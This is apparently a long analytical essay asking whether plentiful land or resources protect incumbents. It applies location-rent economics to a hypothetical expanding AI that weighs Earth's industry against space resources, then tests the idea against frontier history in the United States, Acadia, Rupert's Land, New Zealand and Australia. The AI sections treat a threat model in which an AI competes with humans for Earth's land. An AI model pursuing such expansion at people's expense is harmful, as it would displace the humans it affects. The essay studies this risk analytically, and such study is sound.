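The formula also assumes that people use all the good land near the market before they go farther out. The American economist Henry George argued that in a fast-growing country they don't. In *Effect of the Expectation Raised by Material Progress*, a chapter of his book *Progress and Poverty*, he described a settler leaving the East Coast to find free land. The settler passes "half-tilled farms" and large unfarmed areas whose owners are waiting for prices to rise. When he reaches free land, he claims more than he can use because he also expects prices to rise, and the next settler has to go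 even farther.

George saw the same thing in Marin County, near San Francisco. The owner of a convenient stand of redwoods refused to cut it, so trains carried lumber past it every day from forests much farther away. George gave examples rather than measurements, and he may have overestimated how much land speculators kept out of use. But his point is a problem for the argument that abundance protects incumbents. Settlers can push into an incumbent's territory while there is still plenty of good land close behind them, because its owners won't let them use it.

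Speculation also weakens the protection that distance gives. In the wheat example, land at 150 miles is worthless until the railroad arrives. But someone who expects a railroad in ten years has a reason to claim the land now, before anyone else does. They could displace an incumbent there long before it is worth farming.

### Earth as the nearest resource for an AI

For an AI, the equivalent of von Thünen's town is the place where it can turn energy and materials into more machines. At first that place is Earth, where humans have already built chip factories, power stations, smelters and mines. A modest copper deposit near a working smelter would be worth more to the AI than a far larger deposit in the asteroid belt. To use the distant deposit, it would need rockets, mining machines and a refinery that works in a vacuum, and it would have to build the first of these from materials on Earth.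 Other stars are even harder to use, since the nearest is more than four light-years away.

The amount of industry the AI has to build before the first useful ton arrives is therefore a better measure of distance here than kilometers. The time this takes also matters more than kilometers, and is a separate disadvantage. Earth's resources keep their location rent until the AI has built that industry, however much matter the asteroid belt holds.

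Some parts of Earth would be more attractive to an AI than others. Bardi notes that solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is poor for solar panels but decent for people. This is a Ricardian reason for hope, because people in cloudy places hold land that an AI would rank below the Sahara. But existing factories and power lines are mostly close to cities, so an AI in a hurry might prefer a mediocre site next to a power station to an excellent one in the middle of a desert.

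### Could energy from space overtake energy on Earth early?

The best reply is that Earth's advantage might not last long. By Bardi's figures, sunlight in orbit is about seven times as strong as the average at the best sites on the ground, and he puts the practical advantage at ten to fifteen times. Suppose a square meter of solar panel costs $100 to install on the ground. If a panel in orbit produces seven times as much energy over the same lifetime, it breaks even at $700, which leaves $600 for launch, shielding and everything else that only the orbital version needs. Fifteen times the energy would leave $1,400. At these illustrative prices, orbit could become the cheaper place to get energy well before launch is close to free.

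Computing also has an advantage over wheat because its product weighs nothing. A farmer has to haul every bushel to town, whereas a satellite can send its results down by radio or laser. An AI could therefore put its computers far from Earth without paying much to get the output back. In the formula, *f* would be close to zero for everything except the machines.

Companies have begun trying to run AI in orbit. In June 2026 SpaceX revealed the design of AI1, a solar-powered satellite for low Earth orbit. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) puts its power at 150 kilowatts and describes its economics as unproven. Nearly 6,700 of these satellites would be needed to match the power of a one-gigawatt data center on the ground. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* reports that SpaceX plans to launch the first in late 2027, and lists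 heat, radiation, bandwidth, repairs and launch costs as the main obstacles.

A satellite needs a way to shed heat as well as sunlight for power. It has no air or water to carry heat away, so it has to radiate it. A flat plate at 27°C can radiate at most about 920 watts per square meter, counting both sides. At that temperature, a 150-kilowatt satellite would need a radiator of at least 160 square meters, which someone would have to pay to launch. A hotter radiator could be smaller, but the chips would have to tolerate the heat.

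Even if orbit becomes cheaper, an AI might still use sites on Earth. That depends on how much energy it wants, just as the effect of the railroad depended on how much wheat people wanted. If it wants a fixed amount, energy from space would replace energy from the ground, as in the last column of the table. An AI that always wants more is like a town that will buy any amount of wheat at $1.00, so it would keep its sites on Earth as well.

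Building in space would also increase demand for some of Earth's resources at first, because early satellites would need chips, metal and fuel from the ground. Cheaper launches would make it easier for an AI to reach the asteroids, but also to ship Earth's materials into orbit, much as American railroads carried settlers west and their wheat back east. Smith's proposal to develop space faster could therefore increase competition over Earth in the early years, even if it could reduce it in the long run.

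Bardi's case is stronger once space has its own mines and factories. Lifting minerals out of Earth's deep gravity well takes a lot of energy, so the Moon and the asteroids would be better suppliers to a factory in orbit. In von Thünen's terms, the town would then be in space, and Earth would be one of the remote fields. Earth would lose much of its location rent, though an AI could still want its sunlight.

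The most useful evidence would show how soon that could happen. Two measures to watch are the full cost of running a computer in orbit, including launch, cooling and replacement, compared with the cost on the ground, and the share of a satellite's mass that machines can make from lunar or asteroid material. Machines will probably make structural metal and solar panels from this material long before advanced chips, and until they can make the chips too, an AI in space would still depend on factories on Earth. It would also help to know whether companies that put data centers in orbit build fewer on the ground. If they keep building as many as they can in both places, cheap energy in space is adding to what they use without reducing what they use on Earth.

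## The United States frontier: abundant land and near-total dispossession

In his First Inaugural Address in March 1801, Thomas Jefferson said that Americans had "room enough for our descendants to the thousandth and thousandth generation". At 25 years per generation, even one thousand generations would take 25,000 years. The United States is therefore a good test of the argument from abundance.

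The United States then ended at the Mississippi River. Lee (2017), in *Accounting for Conquest*, calculates that in 1803 Indigenous nations still held about half of that area, or 406,000 of 830,000 square miles. People therefore already lived on much of the land Jefferson described. That year Jefferson bought France's claim to the Louisiana Territory, which lay west of the Mississippi and added at least 811,000 square miles. France controlled very little of this land. It sold preemption, the exclusive right to take or buy land from the nations that lived there.

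Land stayed plentiful for decades. Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, compiled data on 1,855 counties that Indigenous nations first ceded (formally transferred) to the United States between 1790 and 1871. In 1830, when Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, these counties had on average fewer than four settlers per square mile, or about 166 acres per settler. But by 1871, within a lifetime of Jefferson's speech, the nations of the Louisiana Territory had already given up nearly 77 percent of the land they would ever cede there, according to Lee.

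### What Indigenous nations have left

In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, Farrell, Burow and colleagues compared each tribe's earliest documented location in the contiguous United States with the land it holds today. They combined treaties, court records, government lists of cessions and the nations' own archives. They recorded past locations as the modern counties where a tribe had lived, and took present lands from detailed census maps of reservations and other recognized tribal areas.

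They measured the loss in two ways. The first method counts each piece of land once, and it shows Indigenous land falling from about 7 million square kilometers to 427,000, a loss of 93.9 percent. The second counts land once for each tribe that used it, and it gives a loss of 98.9 percent. If three tribes once used a valley and one still holds it, the first method counts no loss and the second counts a loss of two-thirds. People usually quote the second figure, but the first better measures how much of the country passed out of Indigenous hands. The difference matters because the average place in the historical data is linked to nearly eight tribes, sometimes at different dates.

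Both figures are rough. Recording a whole county when a tribe lived in only part of it overstates the original territory, while gaps in the records understate it. The present-day total also includes statistical areas in Oklahoma, which are not the same as land that a nation controls. But no plausible correction would make the loss modest.

Of the tribes in the historical data, 42.1 percent have no federally or state-recognized land today. Those that still have land all have less than before. They hold on average 2.6 percent of their former area, and half of them hold 0.4 percent or less. The typical distance between a tribe's old and new lands is 131 kilometers, and the longest is 2,774 kilometers. These figures measure removal and confinement and do not include deaths.

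The land that remains is worse in some respects. Compared with the historical lands, it has nearly two more days a year above 100°F, gets 23 percent less rain and snow, and is 19 percent less likely to lie over a basin containing oil or gas. But it is also lower and less rugged, which generally makes farming easier. Farrell and colleagues call the evidence on farming mixed, and add that the loss of land was the biggest limit on what tribes could grow.

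Settlers in the 1830s were not choosing land for its oil, so these differences only partly reflect what they wanted at the time. Oklahoma is the clearest example of the government misjudging land. It sent many nations there when it thought little of the territory, which turned out to have a disproportionate share of the oil and gas under tribal areas. An incumbent whose land seems worthless to an expanding power may still be at risk if that power later discovers the land is valuable.

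### Sparse settlement next door

Carlos, Feir and Redish wanted to know whether settlers in one county made it more likely that an Indigenous nation would lose the next. They used a hazard model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here a county "survives" for as long as no nation has ceded any of it, and the hazard is the chance of a first cession in a given decade. The model has the form

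*A*(*y*) = *A*(*y*₀)*e*^(*xβ*)

where *A*(*y*₀) is the baseline hazard, *x* is a list of the county's characteristics and *β* measures how much each one matters. If *β* for some characteristic were 0.7, a county with that characteristic would have about twice the baseline hazard, because *e*^0.7 is about 2.

The characteristics were the county's own settler density, the density of its most densely settled neighbor, and the county's area. The model grouped densities into bins of under 2, 2 to 6, 6 to 18, and 18 to 45 settlers per square mile. Holding a county's own density fixed made it possible to compare counties that had equally few settlers but whose neighbors differed in density.

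Carlos and colleagues found that even sparse settlement in a neighboring county raised the chance of a cession. The table gives their averages for the whole group of counties.

| Decade | Counties with a first cession by the end of the decade | Settlers per square mile at the start | Settlers per square mile in the most settled neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790s | 3% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1810s | 34% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
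| 1820s | 50% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 1830s | 65% | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 1850s | 76% | 10.2 | 16.0 |
| 1860s | 92% | 15.7 | 25.0 |

If the settlers in a county with six per square mile, the top of the second bin, lived in families of five and each family claimed 160 acres, they would occupy only about 30 percent of the county. Some of the rest would be swamp or rock, but settlers were plainly putting pressure on new counties before they had filled the old ones.

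One reason is that even empty land could be hard to buy. In 1820 the government sold land for $1.25 an acre, in cash, with a minimum of 80 acres, so the smallest purchase cost $100, or a hundred days' wages for a farm worker in Massachusetts. The government also had to survey land before selling it, which took time. Many families therefore settled illegally wherever they could, and often couldn't tell whether they were on public land or Indigenous land.

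In 1807 Congress authorized the army to remove squatters, but the army rarely did. As squatters became more numerous, they gained political influence. In 1830 Congress gave them the first right to buy up to 160 acres at the minimum price, and in 1841 it made this right permanent. The public domain was enormous, but poor families had access to much less of it, and squatting was a way to get more.

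### What the county data can't tell us

Carlos and colleagues included only counties that had a first cession by 1871, so their model can show what made a cession happen sooner, but not what would have prevented one.

It also does not prove that nearby settlers caused the cession. Good soil or a navigable river could have attracted settlers to one county and made the government want the next one too. Settlers might also have moved to the edge of Indigenous territory because they expected the government to open it soon. In either case, settler density and cessions would rise together even if settlers had no effect on cessions.

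The population figures are another weakness. They come from estimates that spread small numbers of people over whole modern counties. No county appears empty as a result, so the lowest bin combines counties with no settlers and counties with a few. In the *Online Appendix For Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (2022), Carlos and colleagues repeated the analysis with population data from maps published in 1898. The timing changed, but land next to settlers still had only a small chance of remaining under Indigenous control in 1870.

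Sometimes the cession clearly came before the pressure from settlers. In 1851 the Dakota ceded about 35,000 square miles in and around present-day Minnesota. The treaty commissioners told Congress that an "overwhelming tide of migration" needed the land. Treaties Matter's *1851 Dakota Land Cession Treaties* points out that there was no such tide. The 1850 census had counted fewer than 6,100 settlers in the whole territory, and they already had more than 9,000 square miles of ceded land, or over 900 acres each.

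Land speculators wanted the cession so they could attract migrants who would otherwise go to Iowa or Wisconsin. Fur traders wanted it because the Dakota owed them almost half a million dollars, according to the traders' own books, and the government's payment for the land would cover the debt. The government promised $3.75 million, but the Dakota received little of it.

The settlers in Minnesota had more land than they could use, but the Dakota still lost theirs because other people could make money from the transfer. This case weakens the claim that crowding drove cessions, and it weakens the argument that abundance protects incumbents even more.

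### Michigan and Georgia

Native nations in different parts of the East fared very differently in the 1830s, even though they all faced the same federal government and the same western lands were available to settlers. The amount of land elsewhere therefore probably did not decide whether a nation could stay.

In 1838 federal officials were encouraging the Indigenous communities of Michigan to move west. Most refused, and one group told the officials, "We do not wish to go West: we object to it entirely". Only 651 of roughly 8,000 people left. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with savings from payments for earlier cessions. Carlos and colleagues think the communities managed to stay because Michigan's soil, resources and climate made settlers less eager for land there than in Georgia.

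The Cherokee in Georgia held land suited to cotton, and many of them farmed it well enough to produce a surplus. *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act* (Jenkins and Gray, 2023) describes how Georgia added Cherokee territory to its counties in 1828 and then extended state law over it. Prospectors reported gold there in 1829, and white settlers arrived in large numbers. Georgia surveyed the land and gave it away in a lottery in 1832.

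The Cherokee had done much of what white Americans said they wanted from them. They had a written constitution modeled on the American one and their own newspaper. None of this protected them from losing their land, and their farms made it more attractive to take.

In December 1835 a federal negotiator met a few hundred Cherokee at New Echota and persuaded them to sign a treaty giving up all the nation's eastern land. The principal chief, John Ross, opposed it, and the nation's council had rejected a similar treaty two months earlier. The Senate ratified it anyway, by 31 votes to 15, but it would have failed if one supporter had voted no. In May 1838 soldiers began forcing the Cherokee from their homes.

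Abundance in the West was the same for Michigan and Georgia, so it can't explain the difference between them. The value of the incumbents' own land is a better explanation. But these are only two cases, and they differed in other ways. In 1802, long before the gold rush, the federal government had promised Georgia that it would end Indigenous land claims there, and Georgia's politicians had demanded ever since that it do so.

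Even in Michigan, Native people had only partial protection. Weak demand for land saved most of them from removal, but they had already ceded land and were confined to reservations that officials regarded as temporary.

### California's unratified treaties

In 1851 federal negotiators signed 18 treaties with more than a hundred nations in California. The nations agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million, or 11 percent of the total. The treaties reached the Senate during the gold rush, and California's senators opposed them.

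One of them, John Weller, explained why in 1852. Six of the proposed reservations were in one of the state's best mining counties. He predicted that miners would enter the reservations as soon as digging there became more profitable than digging elsewhere, and that "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders". The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost their land without compensation.

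Weller was applying Ricardo's reasoning about grain to gold, and he added that the reservations would become relatively more attractive each time miners exhausted a rich claim.

He was also a politician defending his own vote, so we shouldn't treat his prediction as neutral evidence. It was never tested in California because the treaties never took effect, but something very similar happened in the Black Hills of Dakota. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty reserving that land for the Sioux. After minerals were discovered there, it took more than 7 million acres under an 1876 agreement that it obtained by threatening the Sioux with starvation.

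Weller also argued against creating the reservations on the grounds that miners would probably invade them eventually.

### Somewhere to send people

Land in the West helped the government remove Indigenous nations from the East. Before 1803, officials who wanted to move Indigenous people could only push them toward the edges of the country. The Louisiana Purchase gave officials a much larger area to send them to. Jefferson drafted a constitutional amendment that would have let Congress exchange land west of the Mississippi for Indigenous homelands in the East, though he later decided he didn't need it.

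For the next 25 years, presidents urged Native nations to accept such exchanges, and most declined. Andrew Jackson pressed much harder. In his first annual message to Congress, in December 1829, he proposed setting aside a district in the West and said that moving there "should be voluntary". But in practice, Native people could either move or submit to the laws of states that wanted them gone.

The Indian Removal Act of 1830 put this plan into law. It authorized the president to exchange western land for eastern land, provided $500,000 for the purpose, and let him promise that the United States would "forever secure and guaranty" the new country to each nation and its heirs. The land would go back to the United States if the nation died out or abandoned it.

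The Choctaw were the first to sign a removal treaty under the Indian Removal Act. They gave up 11 million acres in the East and received 15 million in what is now Oklahoma. The government could offer more land than it took because settlers had little use for the western land yet. The Choctaw lost their homes and land that cotton planters wanted immediately.

The United States moved the eastern nations onto western land it had obtained from the Quapaw and the Osage in 1818 and 1825. Removing them from Mississippi and Georgia therefore depended on these earlier cessions.

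Then settlers reached the new lands too. The 1850s brought a burst of treaties that opened Kansas to settlers and removed nations from it, many of which had come there from the East. Lee traces the history of one area of western Oklahoma, north of the Canadian River:

- The Osage ceded it in 1825.
- The United States gave part of it to the Creek, who had to leave the Southeast, and the Creek gave it back in 1856.
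- The Comanche and Kiowa ceded a much larger area in 1867 that included it.
- The government made it part of a Cheyenne and Arapaho reservation in 1869, and then opened the surplus to homesteaders under an act of 1891.

Because of overlaps like these, nations ceded 576 million acres within the Louisiana Territory, which contains only 519 million. Some areas changed hands several times. The United States also took about 28 million acres there without any cession.

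Defenders of removal said it protected Indigenous people from settlers. Jackson believed the dispute in the South would end in bloodshed unless the federal government stepped in, and we can't rule out that some nations would have suffered even more if they had stayed. But the protection depended on settlers not wanting the nations' new land, and within about 25 years they wanted it. By then the United States was stronger and could break its promises with less risk.

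The historian Claudio Saunt argues that removal was avoidable. He thinks opponents in Congress could have delayed it for a few years, after which the financial panic of 1837 and then the conflict over slavery would have stopped it. Jenkins and Gray reply that this would have taken a series of unlikely events. Northern towns and churches did send Congress many petitions against the Indian Removal Act, and the House then passed it only narrowly, so some Americans clearly cared what happened to the incumbents. The western land made the opponents' case harder, because Jackson could present expulsion as an exchange of land.

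### Worse terms and low prices

As more settlers arrived, Indigenous land became more valuable. This should have helped Indigenous nations get better terms, had they been able to refuse to sell.

American Indians lost nearly all their land despite its abundance. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) uses a computer to compare the wording of about 600 treaties and other agreements from 1784 to 1911. It places them on a scale from conciliatory, marked by words such as "friendship" and "peace", to harsh, marked by words such as "relinquish" and "reservation".

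Indigenous nations began to get worse terms from the United States in the 1820s. Spirling attributes the decline to the growing power of the United States relative to those nations. He found little change in 1871, which historians had thought might be the turning point because Congress then ended the president's power to make treaties with Indigenous nations.

His scale measures language, so it doesn't show how much money a nation received. Lee used reports by government accountants to work out what the United States had originally paid for 222 cessions in the Louisiana Territory between 1804 and 1970. Indigenous nations had sued the United States for more than a century for underpaying them, and the accountants retrieved old payment records to limit the awards.

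The United States paid these Native nations an average of 31.3 cents an acre for their land, in 1803 dollars, but the median was only 3.4 cents. That was barely more than the roughly 2.9 cents an acre it had paid France for the right to deal with them.

From 1820, the government's minimum resale price was $1.25 an acre, about 37 times the median payment and four times the average. Not all of the difference was profit, since the government had to survey the land and some of it never sold at that price. From 1854 it could sell land that had been on the market for 30 years for as little as 12.5 cents an acre, and from 1862 it gave homesteads to people who farmed them for five years. The ratios are approximate because the prices come from different years.

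The abundance of land does not explain the low payments, because later court cases found that the land had been worth far more. Slate's *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase* gives the example of the Sac and Fox, who ceded 3.6 million acres on both sides of the Mississippi in 1804 for about half a cent an acre. In 1973 a federal commission found that the part west of the river had been worth 60 cents an acre at the time, or 120 times as much.

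In 1874 the government took more than 12 million acres in Montana from the Blackfeet and three other tribes and paid nothing. A court later valued the land at 50 cents an acre. It then deducted what the government had spent on the tribes, including the cost of sending their children to boarding schools, which left about 5 cents an acre.

Prices were low mainly because the sellers had few options. Preemption barred Native nations from inviting competing bids from other countries, and every negotiation took place under the threat of force. The United States usually paid something, and some officials believed it should. But treaties were also cheaper than war, so the payments are weak evidence that it was willing to give anything up for the incumbents' sake.

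### Did disease do the work?

The most serious objection to using this history as a test is that epidemics, more than desire for land, may have destroyed Indigenous control of North America. Epidemics had often weakened Indigenous nations before the United States began to negotiate with them, which may partly explain why treaty terms got worse.

The Cherokee, the Choctaw and the nations of California were still living on their land when the United States set out to acquire it. Disease lowered *k*, the cost of seizing the incumbent's holding, but the land's cotton, gold and resale value explain much better why the United States wanted it.

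Displacement also contributed to disease. The Choctaw traveled west in the early 1830s without enough food, clothing or shelter, and contracted cholera, malaria, typhoid and yellow fever on the way. About 2,500 of roughly 20,000 died. The Chickasaw lost 500 to 600 of about 4,000 people, mainly to smallpox, although many had been vaccinated.

The first Cherokee to leave in 1838 suffered so badly from measles and fever that the government suspended the removal, but it kept about 16,000 others in camps in Tennessee. Around 2,000 of them died there before the journey resumed that October. In all, removal killed about 5,000 of the 21,000 Cherokee. Excluding these deaths from the count because they were due to disease would leave out some of the worst effects of the decision to take the land.

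We don't have a good way to separate the effects of earlier epidemics from those of the demand for land. But depopulation should have strengthened the argument from abundance, because fewer incumbents needed less land, which left more for everyone else and made it easier to spare them. In Minnesota in 1851, about 6,100 settlers and 8,000 Dakota had roughly 44,000 square miles between them, about three square miles per person. The United States still reduced the Dakota homeland to a strip 20 miles wide.

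## Frontiers where the outcome differed

The American record might reflect something peculiar to the United States. On other frontiers with plenty of land, newcomers lived beside the incumbents for a century or more, or paid for land they could have seized. The table compares five frontiers using the same questions.

| Frontier | Unused land | Did newcomers want the land incumbents used? | Were incumbents useful to them? | Cost of force | How it ended |
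|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acadia, 1605–1755 | Plenty | Mostly not; they farmed tidal marsh | Yes, as fur suppliers | High | Over a century of peace, until Britain removed the settlers and then took Mi'kmaq land |
| Rupert's Land, 1670–1870 | Vast | Rarely | Yes, as trappers and food suppliers | High | Little loss of land before 1870, then confinement on the prairies |
| New Zealand, from 1840 | Plenty at first | Yes, increasingly | Yes, in the early years | High until the late 1860s | Māori owned about 8% of the land by 1920 |
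| Australia, from 1788 | Vast, but much of it desert | Yes, wherever there was grass and water | Rarely at first, later as ranch workers | Usually low | No treaty; death, removal and subordination |
| Argentina, 1878–1885 | Vast | Increasingly by the 1870s | Little | High at first, then low | Rapid conquest; death, captivity and forced labor |

### What five cases can support

All five frontiers had plenty of unused land, and on all of them the incumbents eventually lost most of the land that newcomers wanted. But we can't infer from this how often abundance fails to protect incumbents, because the cases weren't chosen at random. Acadia, for example, is included because historians already knew it as an exception. Choosing only fur-trading regions could make abundance seem to protect incumbents, while choosing only gold rushes could make it seem not to.

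The outcome also depends on when we measure it. Acadia in 1750 would have seemed like proof that settlers and incumbents could share a country indefinitely, and Rupert's Land in 1860 would have seemed even stronger evidence.

Five cases are also too few to separate the causes. On the two frontiers where peace lasted longest, newcomers mostly wanted different land, incumbents supplied furs, and war would have been expensive. Any one of these, or all three together, could have kept the peace. The cases aren't fully independent, since officials carried ideas from one colony to another. George Grey, for example, governed South Australia before New Zealand.

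The table also doesn't include a frontier where land was scarce from the start, so it can't show whether abundance at least delayed the losses. In a fair test, researchers would include every frontier that met a rule fixed in advance, and someone who didn't know the outcomes would answer the other questions. Until somebody does that, the best evidence comes from comparing different parts of one frontier, or the same place before and after a change.

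### Acadia

French settlers first came to Acadia, now mostly Nova Scotia, in 1605. The Mi'kmaq already lived there, fishing along the coast and hunting inland. Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, report that the settler population grew from about 500 in 1671 to 16,000 in 1755, while disease had reduced the Mi'kmaq to between 2,200 and 2,500. By then the settlers, known as Acadians, outnumbered the Mi'kmaq by more than six to one and were well armed. Even so, historians describe more than a century of exceptionally peaceful relations between the two groups.

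Candela and Geloso explain this by who would have paid for a war. Suppose a war costs £2,000 and could gain each of 100 settlers land worth £10. If the settlers have to pay themselves, each spends £20 to gain £10, so they don't go to war. If a million taxpayers in Europe share the cost, each pays about half a penny and hardly notices, while the settlers get their land for almost nothing.

Acadians could not expect a government to pay for their wars. France neglected the colony, collected no taxes there and provided hardly any courts. Britain, which took over in 1713, governed almost as lightly. The settlers ran their own affairs through parish assemblies that usually needed near-unanimous agreement, and Mi'kmaq leaders also had to agree unanimously before going to war. A small group that wanted land would therefore have struggled to draw everyone else into a fight. In Quebec, by contrast,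 France sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to defend a colony of 3,215 people, and the soldiers campaigned against the Mohawk.

The rival explanation is that the settlers didn't need Mi'kmaq land. They farmed salt marshes along the Bay of Fundy, building earth dikes with valves that let fresh water out and kept seawater from coming in. After two or three years, enough salt had drained from the soil for them to plant crops. By 1755 they had reclaimed about 13,000 acres of marsh and cleared only about 500 acres of forest. Together that was less than an acre per person, while American homesteaders claimed 160 acres per family.

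Wicken (1994) argues in *Encounters with Tall Sails and Tall Tales* that the Mi'kmaq and the Acadians could share the country because they used it differently. He also finds evidence that the settlers needed permission. In 1724 a French governor reported that several Acadian families were living on land the Mi'kmaq had given them. In 1732 a Mi'kmaw man who said he was king of that country forbade a settler to build a storehouse for the British near Minas.

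These explanations overlap, because Candela and Geloso include the marshes in theirs. They argue that the dikes were expensive and that a war could have ruined them, so building them made the settlers' promise to stay near the coast more believable. Why the settlers chose the marshes remains in dispute. It may have been partly because they lacked the means to fight for the forest. But the marshes were also better farmland, with no stumps to pull, and many settlers came from a part of western France where people already knew how to drain wetlands. Acadian fields yielded about 15 bushels of grain an acre, against fewer than 9 in Quebec. With land that good, the settlers would have had little reason to clear forest even with an army to support them.

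Candela and Geloso reply that the uplands were good farmland too, and that Acadia was too rich for poverty to explain the peace. They estimate that its output per person in 1701 was 1.7 to 2.1 times Quebec's. This shows that Acadia was worth fighting over, but it is weaker evidence that the settlers would have wanted the forest, because much of the wealth came from land they had made themselves.

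Trade gave both sides another reason to avoid war. The Mi'kmaq supplied furs, and the settlers supplied food, cloth and tools. But Candela and Geloso point out that other colonies fought their Native neighbors despite having far larger fur trades, perhaps twenty times as large. Trade alone was therefore not enough to protect incumbents.

The Mi'kmaq also fought other newcomers during these years. The historian Thomas Peace notes in *A Reluctant Engagement* that they captured at least 13 fishing vessels off their coasts between 1677 and 1710. Most of these attacks were part of wider wars with New England, but the fishermen also used the same waters as the Mi'kmaq, who depended on the sea. This fits the idea that competition for the same resources made conflict more likely. It also fits Candela and Geloso's explanation, because New England had a much stronger government.

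Relations with the Acadians also had limits. Acadian dikes destroyed marshes that attracted waterfowl, and Mi'kmaq hunters sometimes killed cattle that strayed into the woods. After the British captured the Acadian capital in 1710, some Mi'kmaq threatened to burn the homes of Acadians who interfered with attacks on trading ships. Candela and Geloso say that intermarriage brought the two peoples together, but Wicken finds no marriages between Acadians and Mi'kmaq in the surviving records of the farming settlements. Such marriages were common only on the Atlantic coast, where a few settlers lived by fishing and trading.

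The arrangement might not have lasted. The Acadian population was growing by 4.7 percent a year, fast enough to double every 15 years. At that rate it would have reached about 130,000 by 1800, and the settlers might have run out of convenient marsh.

In 1755 British forces began expelling the Acadians. They deported at least 7,000 people, and about 3,500 more fled. New England colonists had wanted the Acadians' farms for decades, and the governor of Massachusetts depended on an elected assembly for his salary. *British Public Debt, the Acadian Expulsion and the American Revolution* (Geloso 2018) says that the British government opposed the expulsion but ended up paying for it. This illustrates how people want a conquest more when someone else covers the cost. The Acadians had become incumbents themselves, and the empty forest nearby did not protect them, because other settlers wanted land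 that was ready to farm.

After the Acadians were removed, the Mi'kmaq faced settlers backed by a government. In the 1760s British settlers took village sites for farms, shipyards and lumber mills. Officials later confined the Mi'kmaq to reserves, which they gradually reduced at the request of local settlers. The new settlers had more military support than the Acadians and also wanted more of the land that the Mi'kmaq used, so the comparison doesn't settle the argument about the earlier peace.

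### Rupert's Land

In 1670 Charles II of England gave the Hudson's Bay Company a monopoly on trade in the lands whose rivers flow into Hudson Bay. This territory, Rupert's Land, covered about 1.5 million square miles, mostly in what is now Canada. The company relied on Cree and other Indigenous trappers for furs. People on the plains also supplied pemmican, a mixture of dried buffalo meat and fat that fed the crews who moved the furs.

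The company had reason to leave the trappers where they were, because they needed territory to trap in and its small staff could not have done the work themselves. Usefulness protected the people of the Inca Empire much less. Their labor was one reason for conquering them, since a miner or a servant can work on someone else's terms and far from home. So an incumbent's usefulness protects its land only if the useful work depends on its keeping the land.

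The company also had to pay for its own forts and men, so a war would have hurt its profits. This fits Candela and Geloso's argument about who bears the cost, although they note that the fur trade around Hudson Bay did not prevent repeated violence there.

Settlers could threaten the trade, since farms would drive out fur-bearing animals. The company allowed one colony on the Red River, which began in 1812. But when a British parliamentary committee considered opening more of the territory in 1857, the company's governor, George Simpson, testified that it was unsuitable for settlement. He had previously published a much more flattering description of some of the same land.

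In 1870 the Hudson's Bay Company transferred Rupert's Land to Canada for £300,000. It kept some land around its posts and the right to claim one-twentieth of the most fertile region, so it could now make money from settlers too. Nobody had consulted the people who lived there, and the Métis of Red River, who were of mixed Indigenous and European descent, organized a government to resist the transfer until Canada agreed to terms.

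Canada wanted farmers on the prairies, and from 1872 it offered settlers 160 acres each for a small fee. Between 1871 and 1877 it negotiated seven treaties with Indigenous nations, covering the land from western Ontario to the Rocky Mountains. The treaties promised reserves of either 160 or 640 acres for each family of five. By the end of the 1870s the buffalo had almost disappeared from the Canadian plains, and officials withheld food from hungry people to make them move to the reserves.

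In 1885 some Métis and Cree took up arms. Canada sent several thousand soldiers west, many on the nearly finished transcontinental railway, and put down the uprising within a few months. Officials then began requiring people on many reserves to get a pass before leaving, although no law authorized this. It had taken 15 years for confinement to replace the trade that had gone on across the prairies for two centuries.

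Candela and Geloso say that violence in Canada generally increased after 1867, when Canadians took control of policy from London. Britain had wanted Indigenous allies and had not wanted to pay for frontier wars. A distant government can therefore restrain settlers as well as subsidize them, depending on its interests.

But a change of government can't be the whole explanation, because the northern forests also went to Canada in 1870. Few farmers wanted to live there, and many Cree continued to hunt and trap over large areas for decades. In northern Quebec, the Cree signed their first land treaty in 1975. They negotiated it after the province began a giant hydroelectric project on their rivers in 1971. The project flooded much of their hunting land.

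The prairies and the north make a more informative comparison than anything in the table because both had belonged to the same company and passed to the same country on the same day. Incumbents lost their land much sooner on the prairies, where newcomers could farm it. Those in the north kept theirs longer because it had little value to anyone else, but this protection weakened once the rivers could generate electricity.

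### New Zealand and Australia

British settlers treated Aboriginal Australians considerably worse than they treated Māori, even though land was more abundant in Australia. Australia has about 29 times the area of New Zealand. Even in 1891, after a century of immigration, it had roughly 600 acres per settler, while New Zealand had about 106. If more land meant better treatment, Aboriginal Australians should have fared better than Māori.

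Britain began colonizing Australia in 1788 and had claimed the whole continent by 1829 without buying any of it. In 1835 a settler named John Batman tried to buy land around present-day Melbourne from its Aboriginal owners, but the governor declared the deal void because the land belonged to the Crown. The 1836 legal document establishing South Australia said it would not affect Aboriginal people's right to land they occupied, but the colonists sold the land anyway.

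In New Zealand, Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs in 1840. Boast explains in *Te tango whenua* that in practice the government treated the whole country as Māori land until the Crown acquired it, usually by purchase, although some judges and scholars thought the Crown already owned any land it considered waste. Until the 1860s only the Crown could buy land from Māori, much as only the United States could buy land from Indigenous nations there.

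*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay by a non-specialist, suggests several reasons for the difference. Māori had obtained guns through trade, built sophisticated forts, and had leaders with whom the British could negotiate. Aboriginal people mostly lived in smaller, mobile groups. Britain also colonized New Zealand about 50 years later, when scandals in Australia and a growing humanitarian movement had made some officials more cautious. These reasons are plausible, but they all would have favored Māori, so we can't determine from this comparison how much each one mattered.

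Māori were also useful to settlers. Christchurch City Libraries' *New Zealand Land Wars* says the Crown kept to the treaty at first partly because settlers needed Māori food and partly because Māori outnumbered them. Neither condition lasted. Keenan's *The Fate of the Land* puts the 1858 population at 56,049 Māori and 59,413 settlers. By 1891 there were 41,993 Māori and 624,455 settlers.

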